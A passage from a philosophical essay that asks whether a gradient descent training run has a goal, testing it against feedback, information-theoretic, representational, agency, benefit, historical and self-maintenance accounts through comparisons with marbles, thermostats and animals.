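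The feedback account also handles failure better than an account that requires a system to reach its outcome. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The patient still wants to drink, but the hand bringing a glass of water to the mouth swings more and more. Gradient descent on x² with a learning rate of 1.1 likewise overshoots the minimum by more at each step. On the feedback account, one could say that the run was aiming at a low loss but correcting too strongly.

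However, the separate path does not appear in the pure update rule. The rule x ← 0.8x gives the next value directly from the present one, as the spring's equation does, and does not show whether a computer calculated a slope along the way.

### What a controller can do without looking

A separate signal matters because it carries information. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* says that early work on feedback treated energy as irrelevant: "It was information that went around the circuit." One could therefore require that a goal-seeker act on information about its situation. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove a result that makes this idea precise.

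Let X be the uncertain state of the thing under control. Its entropy, H(X), measures that uncertainty in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit. Open-loop control acts without measuring the state, like a heater on a timer. Closed-loop control measures first, like a thermostat. If C is the controller's own state after the measurement, the mutual information I(X;C) is the average number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about X. Then

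ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy reduction that the closed-loop controller achieves, and ΔH_open is the most that any of its available actions could achieve without a measurement. Each bit of information can therefore add at most one bit to the entropy reduction possible under open-loop control.

Touchette and Lloyd give a short second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once the controller has a reading, it chooses an action and works open-loop from then on. The uncertainty remaining after the reading averages H(X) − I(X;C) bits, and the action can remove at most ΔH_open of it, so the final entropy is at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open. The proof requires ΔH_open to be the largest open-loop reduction from any starting distribution, because a reading changes which states are likely. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled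 Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for repeated rounds of feedback.

The simplest example is a memory cell that is equally likely to contain 0 or 1. A controller must set the cell to 0, but can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't measure the cell first, 0 and 1 remain equally likely whichever action it takes, so ΔH_open is zero. If it measures the cell and flips only a 1, the cell always ends at 0. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, the most that the bound allows.

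If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the cell ends at 0 in 90 percent of cases. Its final entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed about 0.53 bits, the same amount of information that the sensor supplied.

If the controller could instead reset the cell to 0 whatever it contained, it would need no information. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the same is true of dissipative actions in general, which bring different starting states together. For example, a marble in a bowl full of honey settles at the bottom wherever it starts. If it is equally likely to start on the left or the right, settling removes one bit of uncertainty without any measurement of where the marble was.

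This suggests requiring a goal-seeker to reduce uncertainty by more than its available actions could without observation. The marble fails this condition, but a thermostat can meet it, because no fixed heater setting would keep the room near 20 degrees in all weather.

However, the bound concerns uncertainty, not whether the controller reaches its target. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy, as their example shows. A sensor that is always wrong still supplies a full bit of information, because its reading reveals what the cell contains. A controller that treated its readings as correct would flip every 0 and leave every 1. This would remove a full bit of entropy, but the cell would always end at 1 instead of the target, 0. Meeting the information condition can therefore show that a system acts on what it measures, but not what it is aiming at.

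### Where the controller ends

Touchette and Lloyd also study a proportional controller, which estimates how far a number is from its target and subtracts the estimate. With a target of 0, this is the same as one step of gradient descent on ½x² with a learning rate of 1, because the slope of ½x² is x. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 8 units wide, and a sensor reports which one-unit interval it is in. After the subtraction, the number lies in a range 1 unit wide. The controller has removed log₂ 8, or 3, bits of uncertainty, which equals the information the sensor supplied. Subtracting a fixed amount without using the sensor would have shifted the range but not narrowed it.

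On this description, a gradient descent program is a closed-loop controller. It reads a number from memory, calculates the slope there and changes the number accordingly. If the program never updated its reading, it would keep using the first slope it calculated. On x², starting at 3 with a learning rate of 0.1, it would subtract 0.6 at every step, reach the minimum at 0 after five steps and continue to −0.6, −1.2 and beyond.

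But one can also treat the whole update as a single action, x ← 0.8x, which shrinks any range of starting values by a fifth and so removes about 0.32 bits per step. It needs no measurement from outside, so it counts as open-loop control by a dissipative action, like the bowl. The program is the same in both descriptions, but the first draws the system's boundary between the stored number and the machinery that calculates the slope, so that information crosses it, while the second puts both inside the system.

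We can make the same choice with the marble. The push on it at each moment depends on the slope beneath it, so knowing the push is enough to work out the marble's position. If we call the bowl a controller and the push its state, that state carries information about the marble's position, and the marble seems to meet the information condition. A defender of the condition could reply that the computer keeps the slope in its own memory cell, where someone could change it without touching x, whereas the bowl keeps no record of the marble's position. This is a real physical difference, and it is again the presence of a separate signal path.

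But it gives a goal to the computer that simulates the marble, because that computer runs the same line of code. A defender could accept this and say that the computer steers a number to zero, while the marble doesn't steer itself that way. The computer would then have such a goal whenever it simulated something settling, such as Mayr's red-hot iron, if it calculated and stored each change before applying it.

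Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that whether a system seems to have a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. A system shows goal-directed behavior when many starting states lead to few final ones, so that its entropy falls. Since the underlying physics is reversible, the information about the starting state must end up outside the system. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, which opens a door for gas molecules moving one way and closes it for the rest. The gas collects on one side, as if shrinking were its goal, but the demon's memory now records where the molecules were. The entropy of the gas falls while the entropy of the gas and the demon together stays the same, so only the gas on its own seems to have a goal.

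On Samengo's account, an observer can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls, including the marble. To reach its goal repeatedly, a system also needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder, which Samengo calls metabolism in a broad sense. A computer meets this requirement with electricity and a fan.

Under Samengo's criterion, a small change to the √2 program can change whether the whole system has a goal. The program's estimate ends at √2 whether it starts from 1 or 3, so the estimate loses the information about where it began. Suppose the programmer makes the program save every estimate in a log. The estimate behaves as before and still has a goal. But the estimate and the log together now end in different states depending on the start, so the larger system doesn't have a goal until someone deletes the log.

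## The view that a goal must be represented, planned for or learned

A thermostat keeps its target on a dial, and a person who goes out for milk has milk in mind. Some philosophers, including Andrew Woodfield and Frederick Adams in the 1970s, thought of a goal in roughly this way, as an internal state that represents the outcome and helps to produce the behavior. On this view, a separate signal path is not enough for having a goal. A stored slope carries information about where the system is, but the system also needs a state that represents the outcome.

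This view explains unreached goals well. The cat at the empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse and not a bird because of something in its brain, regardless of what appears. A person can head for a shop that closed last year, even though the shop is no longer there to guide them.

Faith's *In Defence of Functional Analysis* gives a reason for looking inside a system even when its behavior is predictable. If one force pushes a ball north and another pushes it west, someone who thinks a single force is pushing it northwest will predict its path perfectly, but the mechanism contains no such force. Similarly, we could predict everything an animal does by attributing a goal to it, even if nothing in the animal corresponds to that goal. For Faith, the goal explains the behavior only if some part of the mechanism plays the matching role.

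### Searching for a high score

Hubinger and colleagues apply a similar idea to machine learning. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm and the searching was done by the person who designed it.

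The definition also avoids the weak form of the triviality objection. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick maximizes some objective, such as one that gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. Nothing in the brick represents this objective, so the brick isn't an optimizer. A rock rolling down a hill seems not to be one for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to some objective.

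Whether plain gradient descent really passes is less clear. Take a model that predicts y by multiplying x by a single parameter w. The training data consist of one example, with x = 2 and y = 9, and w starts at 3. The prediction is 6, which is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the loss is

2 × (6 − 9) × 2 = −12

and with a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 4.2. The program needs the error, −3, to find the slope, but it never has to square it. It could run without ever computing the loss. Adding 7 to the loss for every value of w would leave all the updates unchanged. The program also doesn't try out several values of w and pick the best.

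A defender could say that the run searches in the looser sense that its parameter values keep improving, but in that sense a ball sinking in honey also searches, because its position keeps getting lower. On this reading, only the requirement of a represented objective can exclude the ball.

Some training methods do search in the strict sense. In a backtracking line search, the program calculates the loss at the point where a step would land, and shortens the step if that loss is too high. On x², for example, plain gradient descent starting from 3 with a learning rate of 1.1 overshoots and diverges. With a line search, the program calculates that the first step would raise the loss, so it halves the step. The shorter step would land at −0.3, where the loss is 0.09, and the program accepts it.

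So on a strict reading of the definition, a few extra lines of code turn a training run into an optimizer. This isn't absurd, because the extra lines let the run avoid a failure. But it means that the run isn't an optimizer just because it follows the gradient.

It is also doubtful that a goal-seeker has to search. *Selection vs Control* divides optimizers into two groups, roughly those that try out many options and those that steer a single course, as a guided missile does. It questions Hubinger and colleagues' decision to consider only the first group. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

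### The height of a valley

If a training run doesn't have to search to have a goal, its representation of the objective must distinguish it from a ball rolling downhill. A training program usually contains a formula for the loss, or at least for its slope, along with the desired outputs. A rock on a hillside contains nothing like this, but the relevant comparison is with a ball in a valley that a carpenter has carved to match the loss.

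The height of the carved valley at each point is the loss for the corresponding parameters. In one respect the valley represents the loss more explicitly than a plain gradient descent program does, because anyone can measure the height under the ball, while the program may never compute the loss.

One reply is that a representation has to stand for something other than itself, and the height of a valley doesn't. This is true of natural valleys, but the height of the carved one stands for a network's loss, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for temperature. The defender could answer that it does so only because the carpenter intended it to. But the numbers in a computer also stand for errors in recognizing cats only because an engineer set the computer up that way.

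Another reply is that representations can be wrong. If the slope for a batch of examples is 4 when the slope for the full data set is 6, the computer has stored a poor estimate, whereas the ball can't be mistaken about the slope beneath it. However, the computer follows the slope of the batch exactly, and 4 is a mistake only if it was supposed to describe the full data set. By the same standard, the ball goes wrong wherever the carpenter's chisel slipped, because the surface there doesn't have the slope it was supposed to have.

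Faith's own answer is that representation is something a part does in producing a particular behavior, and that correlation between the part and the outside world is not enough. Faith describes an experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada artificially evolved a neural network to control a small robot. The robot had to keep moving, avoid obstacles and return to a base to recharge. In the most successful robot, the activity of one unit depended on the distance to the base and was highest when the robot was there. The robot used this unit to find its way back.

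A ball's height in a bowl also depends on its distance from the bottom. But its height doesn't guide it down, because only the slope pushes it. This seems to be the right kind of difference. The slope does guide the ball, though, so Faith's criterion doesn't clearly exclude the shape of the bowl.

Faith admits that the criterion has no sharp lower limit. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a vehicle with two light sensors and two motors, in which each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side. The vehicle turns towards the brightest light and moves to it. Faith says it does this without any internal representation, but that one could also describe the wires as passing a representation of the world to the motors. Faith compares that description to talking about the temperature of a few molecules in a vacuum, which is possible but adds little to an account of how they move.

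If the vehicle has the goal of reaching the light, then a system can have a goal without representing it. Some engineers have deliberately built robots without such representations. Faith quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine".

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about one. A wooden valley stores its shape well and resists small knocks. The √2 program stores its 2 but does nothing to protect it. Unless the test also includes a criterion for when stored information is about a goal, the valley might do better on it than the program.

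### Whether a rock can compute

A defender might say that the computer calculates its next step, while the ball simply moves. Hilary Putnam and John Searle questioned whether this difference is objective. On a common account of computation, an object carries out a computation if its physical states can be matched, in the right order, to the states of the computation. Putnam and Searle argued that, on this account, almost any physical object computes almost anything.

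Suppose a rock in the sun is 20.0 degrees at noon, 20.3 at one o'clock and 20.7 at two. Let these temperatures stand for 3, 2.4 and 1.92. Under this mapping, the rock has gone through the first two steps of gradient descent on x², starting from 3, with a learning rate of 0.1.

The usual reply is that a computation also involves what would have happened with other inputs. If the program had started at 5, it would have gone to 4. The list of temperatures doesn't include a state for 5, let alone one that would have led to a state for 4. This reply seems right, and it resembles the earlier answer to the weak form of the objection, where the answer was that one has to name the function before watching its value fall.

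Yet we can easily satisfy this requirement with a dial and a clock. Let a dial reading of d after t ticks stand for the number d × 0.8ᵗ. With the dial at 3, the number goes from 3 to 2.4 to 1.92, and with the dial at 5 it goes from 5 to 4. This works even if someone intervenes. To replace 2.4 with 5 after one tick, they can turn the dial to 6.25, and the next number is 4, as it should be. But the dial never moves by itself, and all the multiplication is in the rule for reading it. So an account of computation also has to limit how much computation that rule can do.

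These restrictions exclude the warm rock and the dial but not the ball. In a parabolic bowl of honey, the ball's distance from the bottom shrinks by a fifth over each interval of a certain fixed length. A ball that starts at 3 is at 2.4 after one interval and 1.92 after two, and a ball that starts at 5 is at 4 after one. The result is still right after someone moves the ball, and reading it only requires measuring the distance. A cup of coffee cooling in a room can do the same calculation with its temperature.

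The computer differs from the ball if its physical parts must match the separate steps of the program, which are finding a slope, multiplying it by the learning rate and subtracting the result. The ball has no separate state for each step, but a computer that carries out x ← 0.8x in one step also fails this requirement. The replies to Putnam and Searle can therefore show that computation is a real feature of some objects and not others without separating gradient descent from the ball.

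### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. Applying this test doesn't require finding a representation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug would, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

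The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but it slips the opposite way on the icy floor a quarter of the time. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it starts choosing left.

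Two further checks identify what the mouse is pursuing. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops adapting to the cheese's location, so its earlier adaptation must have depended on what its choice could achieve.

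A ball that rolls into a valley and stops passes both the main test and the check for what its goal is, if the place where it stops counts as its action and the height of that place as the effect. If someone reshapes the ground so that the valley is on the right instead of the left, the ball stops on the right, so it has adapted to a change in how its position determines its height. If the ground is flat, position makes no difference to height, and the ball stays put whether someone has raised the whole surface or lowered it. The ball's apparent goal is a low height.

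A training run gives the same results. Replacing the loss x² with (x − 1)² makes the run settle at 1 instead of 0, and replacing it with any constant leaves x where it is. This agrees with *Discovering Agents*, which counts the process of reinforcement learning (training on rewards) as an agent but does not generally count the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The finished model is like a ball that someone has glued in place after it stopped.

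If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt. It keeps switching the heater on in the cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. *Discovering Agents* therefore says that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that it forms one together with the process that created it.

A critic might object that the ball doesn't really adapt to the effects of its action, because the new ground pushes on it directly. But gradient descent responds to the loss in a similar way. If someone changes the objective in the √2 program, it adapts only if they also change the line that computes the slope.

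*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its procedure can produce false positives. The paper proves that the procedure finds the right agents under five assumptions, one of which is that only decisions respond to their consequences in the way described. Anyone who denies that the ball makes a decision will say the ball violates this assumption, so the theorem can't settle whether the ball is an agent.

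*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic problem. The test distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanisms", the rules that connect the variables. But it doesn't define what makes something a mechanism, and one can write the same causal model with or without them and get different answers. For example, if the shape of the ground is the mechanism that connects the ball's position to its height, the ball counts as an agent, because it changes its behavior when that mechanism changes. It doesn't count as one if the shape of the ground is an ordinary variable, because the ball then always follows one fixed law, which takes it downhill from wherever it is.

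The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. In the detailed model, *Discovering Agents* finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is a low squared prediction error, which is itself a loss. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that, in a coarser model that leaves out the critic, the system is a single agent whose goal is the reward. Asking whether a training run is an agent therefore requires saying which variables the model includes. This needn't make the test arbitrary, since a company and its employees can all be agents.

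### Learning which world one is in

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's essay for the LessWrong website's *2020 Review*, proposes a stronger condition, that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer any of a class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, Kosoy says, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these dangers need different solutions.

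A rat in a maze meets this condition. If the food is always in the left arm, the rat learns to go left. If the food had always been in the right arm, the same rat would have learned to go right. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because it never detects whether someone has reversed its heater. This difference makes learning more plausible as a condition for being an agent than for having a goal.

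Training is what people mean by machine learning, so a training run seems to meet the learning condition. The same update rule can fit a network to photographs or to speech, with no advance information about which it will get. A ball likewise rolls to the bottom of whatever valley someone puts it in, and its final position carries information about the valley's shape. If this is enough for learning, the condition doesn't exclude the ball.

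A stricter version would require a system to use its experience to get better at steering. The rat does this, because it reaches the food faster on the tenth day than on the first. Plain gradient descent does not, because it applies the same update rule at every step and retains only the current parameters. The network may have learned a great deal about photographs during training, but the rule for lowering the loss has not improved.

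Engineers often use update rules that store more information from earlier steps. Momentum methods add part of the previous step to each new one, but a rolling ball does the same when it keeps some of its velocity. Other methods adjust each parameter's step size according to how large its recent slopes have been, which comes closer to learning about the landscape. However, a river also improves its descent by cutting a channel that carries later water downhill faster. Even people who hold the stricter version of the view must therefore specify what kind of improvement counts.

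*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows how much knowledge very flexible steering would require. Its theorem concerns a decision-maker whose choices stay optimal under every local change to its surroundings and every mixture of such changes. The paper proves that, in almost all cases that meet its assumptions, these choices are enough to work out which variables affect the decision-maker's success, how they cause one another, and with what probabilities. The choices must therefore contain the information in a causal model, although the theorem doesn't show that the decision-maker stores it as a map or diagram.

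The theorem doesn't apply to a ball, which can stop in a shallow valley when a deeper one is nearby. Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way. Real animals aren't optimal under every change, so requiring that would exclude them too.

### Looking ahead

The triviality objection applies especially directly to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to the principle, one can describe systems that persist, from cells to people, as lowering a single quantity called variational free energy. If everything that lasts does this, lowering that quantity can't distinguish an organism from a pebble.

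The quantity depends on a model of how hidden causes produce observations. Let o be an observation, s its hidden cause and q(s) the system's current estimate of the probability of each cause. Then

F = −log p(o) + D(q(s), p(s|o))

The first term is the surprisal, which is high when the observation is improbable. The second measures how far the estimate is from the correct probabilities given the observation. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal.

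For example, suppose it rains on half of all nights, and the street is wet in the morning after 90 percent of rainy nights and 10 percent of dry ones. A wet street has a probability of one half and a surprisal of 1 bit. Someone who sees it but still thinks rain and no rain equally likely has a free energy of about 1.74 bits. If they raise their probability of rain to 90 percent, the correct value, their free energy falls to 1 bit.

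Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept that some very simple systems are goal-directed in a rudimentary sense. They distinguish these from agents by "temporal depth", meaning how far a system's model extends into the past or future. Some systems lower only their current free energy, while others also lower their expected free energy, which requires a model of what would happen if they acted in different ways. A goal is then a future state that the system intends and that may never come about. On this view, they write, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". Like Mayr, they don't count evolution as purposeful.

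By this standard a pebble has no goals, however long it lasts, and neither does a ball. Physicists can derive the path of a frictionless ball by comparing it with other possible paths between the same two points and finding where a quantity called the action is stationary, but the ball doesn't make this comparison. Beni and Friston likewise say that following a path of least action doesn't give a system the kind of agency that people have.

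An ordinary thermostat has no goals in this sense either, since it responds only to the present temperature. A heating system that uses a weather forecast to decide when to start warming the house looks ahead, so it might qualify to a small degree.

Plain gradient descent fails for the same reason as the ordinary thermostat. One can derive its update by predicting the loss after a short step, but the program doesn't make that prediction. On x², extrapolating from the slope at 3 gives a predicted drop in loss from 9 to 5.4 for a step to 2.4. The actual loss there is 5.76, and the program never compares the two. A backtracking line search calculates the loss a step would lead to before taking it, so it has a temporal depth of one step. Whether gradient descent meets this requirement therefore depends on an optional part of the program, as with the requirement to search.

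Temporal depth separates people from pebbles more convincingly than lowering free energy does, but it may leave out simpler animals. Faith describes how a female cricket's breathing tubes are precisely tuned to the male's song, so that she can find him without complicated sound processing. If she is looking for a mate, then an animal can have a goal without modeling the consequences of its actions.

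## The view that a goal must be good for something or explained by its history

A female cricket gains something if she finds a mate, and she can hear males so well because earlier crickets with such hearing left more offspring. Neither is true of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which gains nothing by getting there and doesn't roll because earlier marbles succeeded. Several philosophers think facts like these separate animals from marbles. If they are right, we can't tell from a system's present motion whether it has a goal, and two systems might obey the same equation even though only one has a goal.

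### A marble that keeps an animal upright

Bedau rejects six attempts to show, from how marbles and pendulums work, that they lack goals. He proposes instead that they lack goals because their settling is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs feeds the woodpecker, and a steam engine's governor helps the people who use the engine, but water running downhill need not help anyone.

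Bedau tests this idea by adding a beneficiary while keeping the marble's motion the same. In one example, an animal's organ of balance contains something like a marble in a bowl, and the animal stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, people set a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. He argues that in both cases the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, although it rolls as it did before.

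One could object that the animal's complexity, rather than the benefit, makes the difference. Bedau replies that a complicated solar system could contain a simple settling system without either having a goal. This shows that complexity alone isn't enough, but the animal also has senses, feedback and perhaps representations, which the solar system lacks. The organ example therefore fits views that require those things as well as it fits Bedau's.

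In the instrument example, the goal of measuring the surface belongs to the people, and the marble only contributes to it. Similarly, the developers of a training run benefit from a low loss because it usually means a more accurate model. The run therefore contributes to their goal, but it doesn't follow that the run has a goal of its own.

According to Bedau, X is good for Y, roughly, when Y has interests that don't depend on what anyone else values, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant presumably has no wishes. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. A training run doesn't seem able to be better or worse off either. If a low loss counted as good for the run by definition, a low position would also count as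 good for the marble.

Bedau presents benefit as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. This is sensible, because hot coffee has no goal, even though it cools to a drinkable temperature and this benefits the drinker. One reason to think the coffee has no goal is that it would cool in the same way if nobody wanted to drink it.

### Whether an update happens because it lowers the loss

The philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright proposed a condition that deals with the coffee. As Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states it, a behavior B occurs for the sake of an outcome G if

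1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

For example, a cat crouches by a mousehole because crouching there tends to lead to catching mice. If crouching had never led to a catch for this cat or its ancestors, the cat would probably do something else.

A falling rock meets the first condition if G is a state of lower energy. The second is harder to meet. The rock falls because gravity pulls it, and the drop in its potential energy is a result of the fall, not an additional cause. A rock on a hillside would have rolled the other way if the ground had sloped the other way, but the slope explains both which way the rock rolls and why rolling that way lowers its energy. The drop in energy is therefore not needed to explain the rock's direction.

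A single update of gradient descent works like the rock. The program takes its step because of the slope, and the slope is also why a short step in that direction lowers the loss. If we raise the learning rate until the step overshoots and the loss rises, the program still takes the step, so the update doesn't happen because it lowers the loss. A backtracking line search comes closer to meeting Wright's second condition, because it rejects steps that wouldn't lower the loss enough.

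Engineers, however, choose gradient descent because it tends to lower the loss, and they reduce the learning rate when it doesn't. The run as a whole therefore happens because runs of this kind lower the loss, which meets both of Wright's conditions. Nothing similar explains why a rock rolls down a natural hillside. A similar explanation could apply to a ball rolling down a valley that a carpenter has carved to match the loss, if the carpenter carved it to make the ball roll that way. Wright's account would then distinguish the training run from the rock but not from the ball.

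It is also doubtful that the engineers' choice gives the run a goal rather than just a function. Wright had a parallel formula for functions, on which a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. A chair is in a room because it supports people who sit on it, but supporting them is not the chair's goal. The knee-jerk reflex presumably exists because it helps people stay upright, but it isn't persistent enough to pass Nagel's test for having a goal. A more plausible account might require both the right history and flexible, persistent behavior. A training run and the ball in the carved valley both meet these requirements.

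Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that even intentional human actions have the kind of explanation Wright describes. For example, someone might take a useless pill to cure a cold. The action fails the first condition because the pill doesn't tend to cure colds, but it is still for the sake of a cure. The person's belief that the pill works explains the action. Similarly, the engineers' belief that gradient descent will lower the loss explains why they start a run, even if the run later diverges.

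Other cases suggest that Wright's conditions are too easy to meet. In one that Koons discusses, ice holds open a crack in a rock, and the ice remains because the crack stays open. In another, fast-flowing water keeps a channel free of silt, so the water continues to flow fast. The ice and the current each persist because of an effect they have, but neither seems to have a purpose.

Woodfield would exclude ice and water by requiring a benefit, since neither has any welfare. Koons instead requires a set of functions that mostly support one another, and whose mutual support helps explain why things of that kind exist. A thing's good is then to carry out its main functions successfully. Koons means the definition to cover artifacts as well as organisms, so a training run could qualify. Its parts load examples, calculate slopes and change parameters, and engineers put them together because they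 work together. But a toaster would also have a good in this sense, which is much weaker than Bedau's idea of a thing that can be better or worse off.

### Systems that have to keep themselves going

Bedau doesn't explain why plants have interests and whirlpools don't. A natural suggestion is that a plant has to keep rebuilding itself or it will die. Some theorists think all goals come from this kind of self-maintenance.

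Deacon and García-Valdecasas distinguish "terminal" processes from "target-directed" ones. In a terminal process, outside conditions determine where the change stops. Sugar spreads through tea until it is evenly distributed, and frozen food on a counter warms to room temperature. A target-directed process uses work from a local source to alter what would otherwise happen. For example, someone puts on a coat to slow the loss of body heat or stirs the tea to spread the sugar faster, and in both cases the work is for somebody's benefit.

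They describe an imaginary molecular system, called an autogen, to show how target-directed processes could arise from terminal ones. An autogen contains two kinds of molecule, A and B, each of which speeds up the formation of the other from raw materials nearby. On its own, this reaction would use up the materials, or A and B would drift apart. But the reaction also makes a by-product whose molecules assemble into closed shells, as the proteins around a virus do. Shells form most easily where the reaction is fastest, so they tend to enclose some of A and B. A closed shell keeps these molecules together and stops the reaction before the materials run out. If the shell breaks where there are more raw materials, the reaction starts again and produces the molecules for a new shell.

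Unlike a marble, which does nothing to make or repair its bowl, an autogen rebuilds the container that holds it together. This difference remains even though, as a skeptic could point out, a closed autogen is inert, much like a marble at rest, and breaking its shell only starts reactions that settle down again.

It is less clear that the autogen benefits from this. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that teleology requires an individual that can act on its own behalf and for a beneficiary, and criticizes rival theories of self-maintenance for failing to identify the beneficiary. In the autogen, the only possible beneficiary seems to be the arrangement of molecules that persists. If lasting longer does not benefit a whirlpool, the claim that it benefits an autogen needs an argument.

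Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behavior. They regard an animal's habits as a network whose members depend on one another, and maintaining that network as the animal's highest goal. Lesser goals serve higher ones, as finding a glass serves having a drink. On their account, a failed action is a failure because other activities depended on its success. If goals were simply attractors, the ultimate goal of every animal would be to die, because any state in which an animal ended up would have been its goal.

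They compare behavior to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which sags under the ball and so changes where the ball can roll next. They warn that the agent in this comparison is the whole organization that shapes the ball's path, not the ball itself. In a training run with a fixed data set, the parameters don't even change the loss surface, because the data and the code determine the loss at every point.

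López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to favor states that allow it to continue. They say a system falls short of this if its goal is assigned from outside or if it merely relaxes to equilibrium. A training run meets the first condition, and a marble meets the second. They reserve the term "agency" for systems that also adjust their behavior in anticipation of possible futures.

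Part of López-Díaz and Gershenson's test for self-maintenance is to disable something a system depends on and see whether the system restores it. A cell can replace a damaged enzyme, but an ordinary training run can't restore the line of code that updates the parameters if someone deletes it. They argue that current AI systems lack self-maintenance, but they don't think that only living things could have it.

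An engineer could add a routine that helps the run preserve itself, such as one that compares three stored copies of the program and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. But a low loss would contribute nothing to this self-preservation. In practice, a low loss does help some runs continue, because developers often stop runs that aren't improving. In those cases the developers keep the run going, and the run itself does nothing to stay switched on.

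### Borrowed goals

These accounts lead to a distinction between borrowed goals, which depend on someone else's purposes, and original goals, which don't. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees only because someone built it to control temperature and set the dial, so its goal is borrowed. A training run has at most a borrowed goal of lowering the loss. Its developers find a low loss useful and chose gradient descent for that effect, but the run has no welfare and does nothing to maintain itself. If the loss rises without limit, the developers lose time and money, while the program keeps applying the same rule.

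An example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which Koons retells, supports the distinction. A Nazi-like regime introduces into a minority it hates a gene that makes sight poor and painful, then gradually kills everyone in the minority who doesn't carry it. The gene is common in the group because it damages sight, which seems to satisfy Wright's conditions. But damaging sight is the regime's purpose, and it would be odd to say it is the gene's function in the people who carry it.

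The distinction between a borrowed goal and a thing's own goal can't depend only on where the goal came from. Natural selection gave the cat its hunger, and a trainer may have taught a dog to look for explosives, but the hunger is the cat's own and the search may matter to the dog. A borrowed goal must still depend on someone else's purposes. Suppose all the developers lose interest halfway through a training run and nobody will ever use the model. The run no longer benefits anyone, so on a strict version of Bedau's account it no longer has a goal, although nothing in the computer has changed. Usefulness can disappear this way, but it would be strange if a goal did. So the run's "borrowed goal" may just be the developers' goal, described as if it belonged to the run.

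### Goals that benefit no one

A cat may chase a spot of light it can never catch, and a person may plan a revenge that will ruin everyone involved. Both have goals but gain nothing from them. Bedau allows for some such cases in a note, saying it can be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended that the behavior would be of value. This might cover the revenge, but not the cat's chase, unless cats have beliefs about value. A defender could say that chasing small moving things usually benefits cats. The explanation would then depend on what such behavior usually achieves, not on any benefit from this chase.

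The self-maintenance accounts have similar trouble with smoking, which harms the smoker's body. Barandiaran and Rama partly answer this by arguing that habits maintain themselves too. Each cigarette strengthens the habit, so smoking helps maintain the habit even as it damages the lungs. But they also say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, so it isn't clear that the resulting goal belongs to the smoker.

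A homing missile is another hard case for these accounts, since it destroys itself by reaching its target. They imply that its only goal is one borrowed from the military. This is an objection to them if the missile is a clear example of a goal-seeker, but not if the goal was always the military's.

### Copies without a past

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of a man. Suppose it produces a copy of a hungry cat instead, and the copy settles down beside a mousehole. It seems to be waiting for a mouse, although it has no ancestors and has never caught anything.

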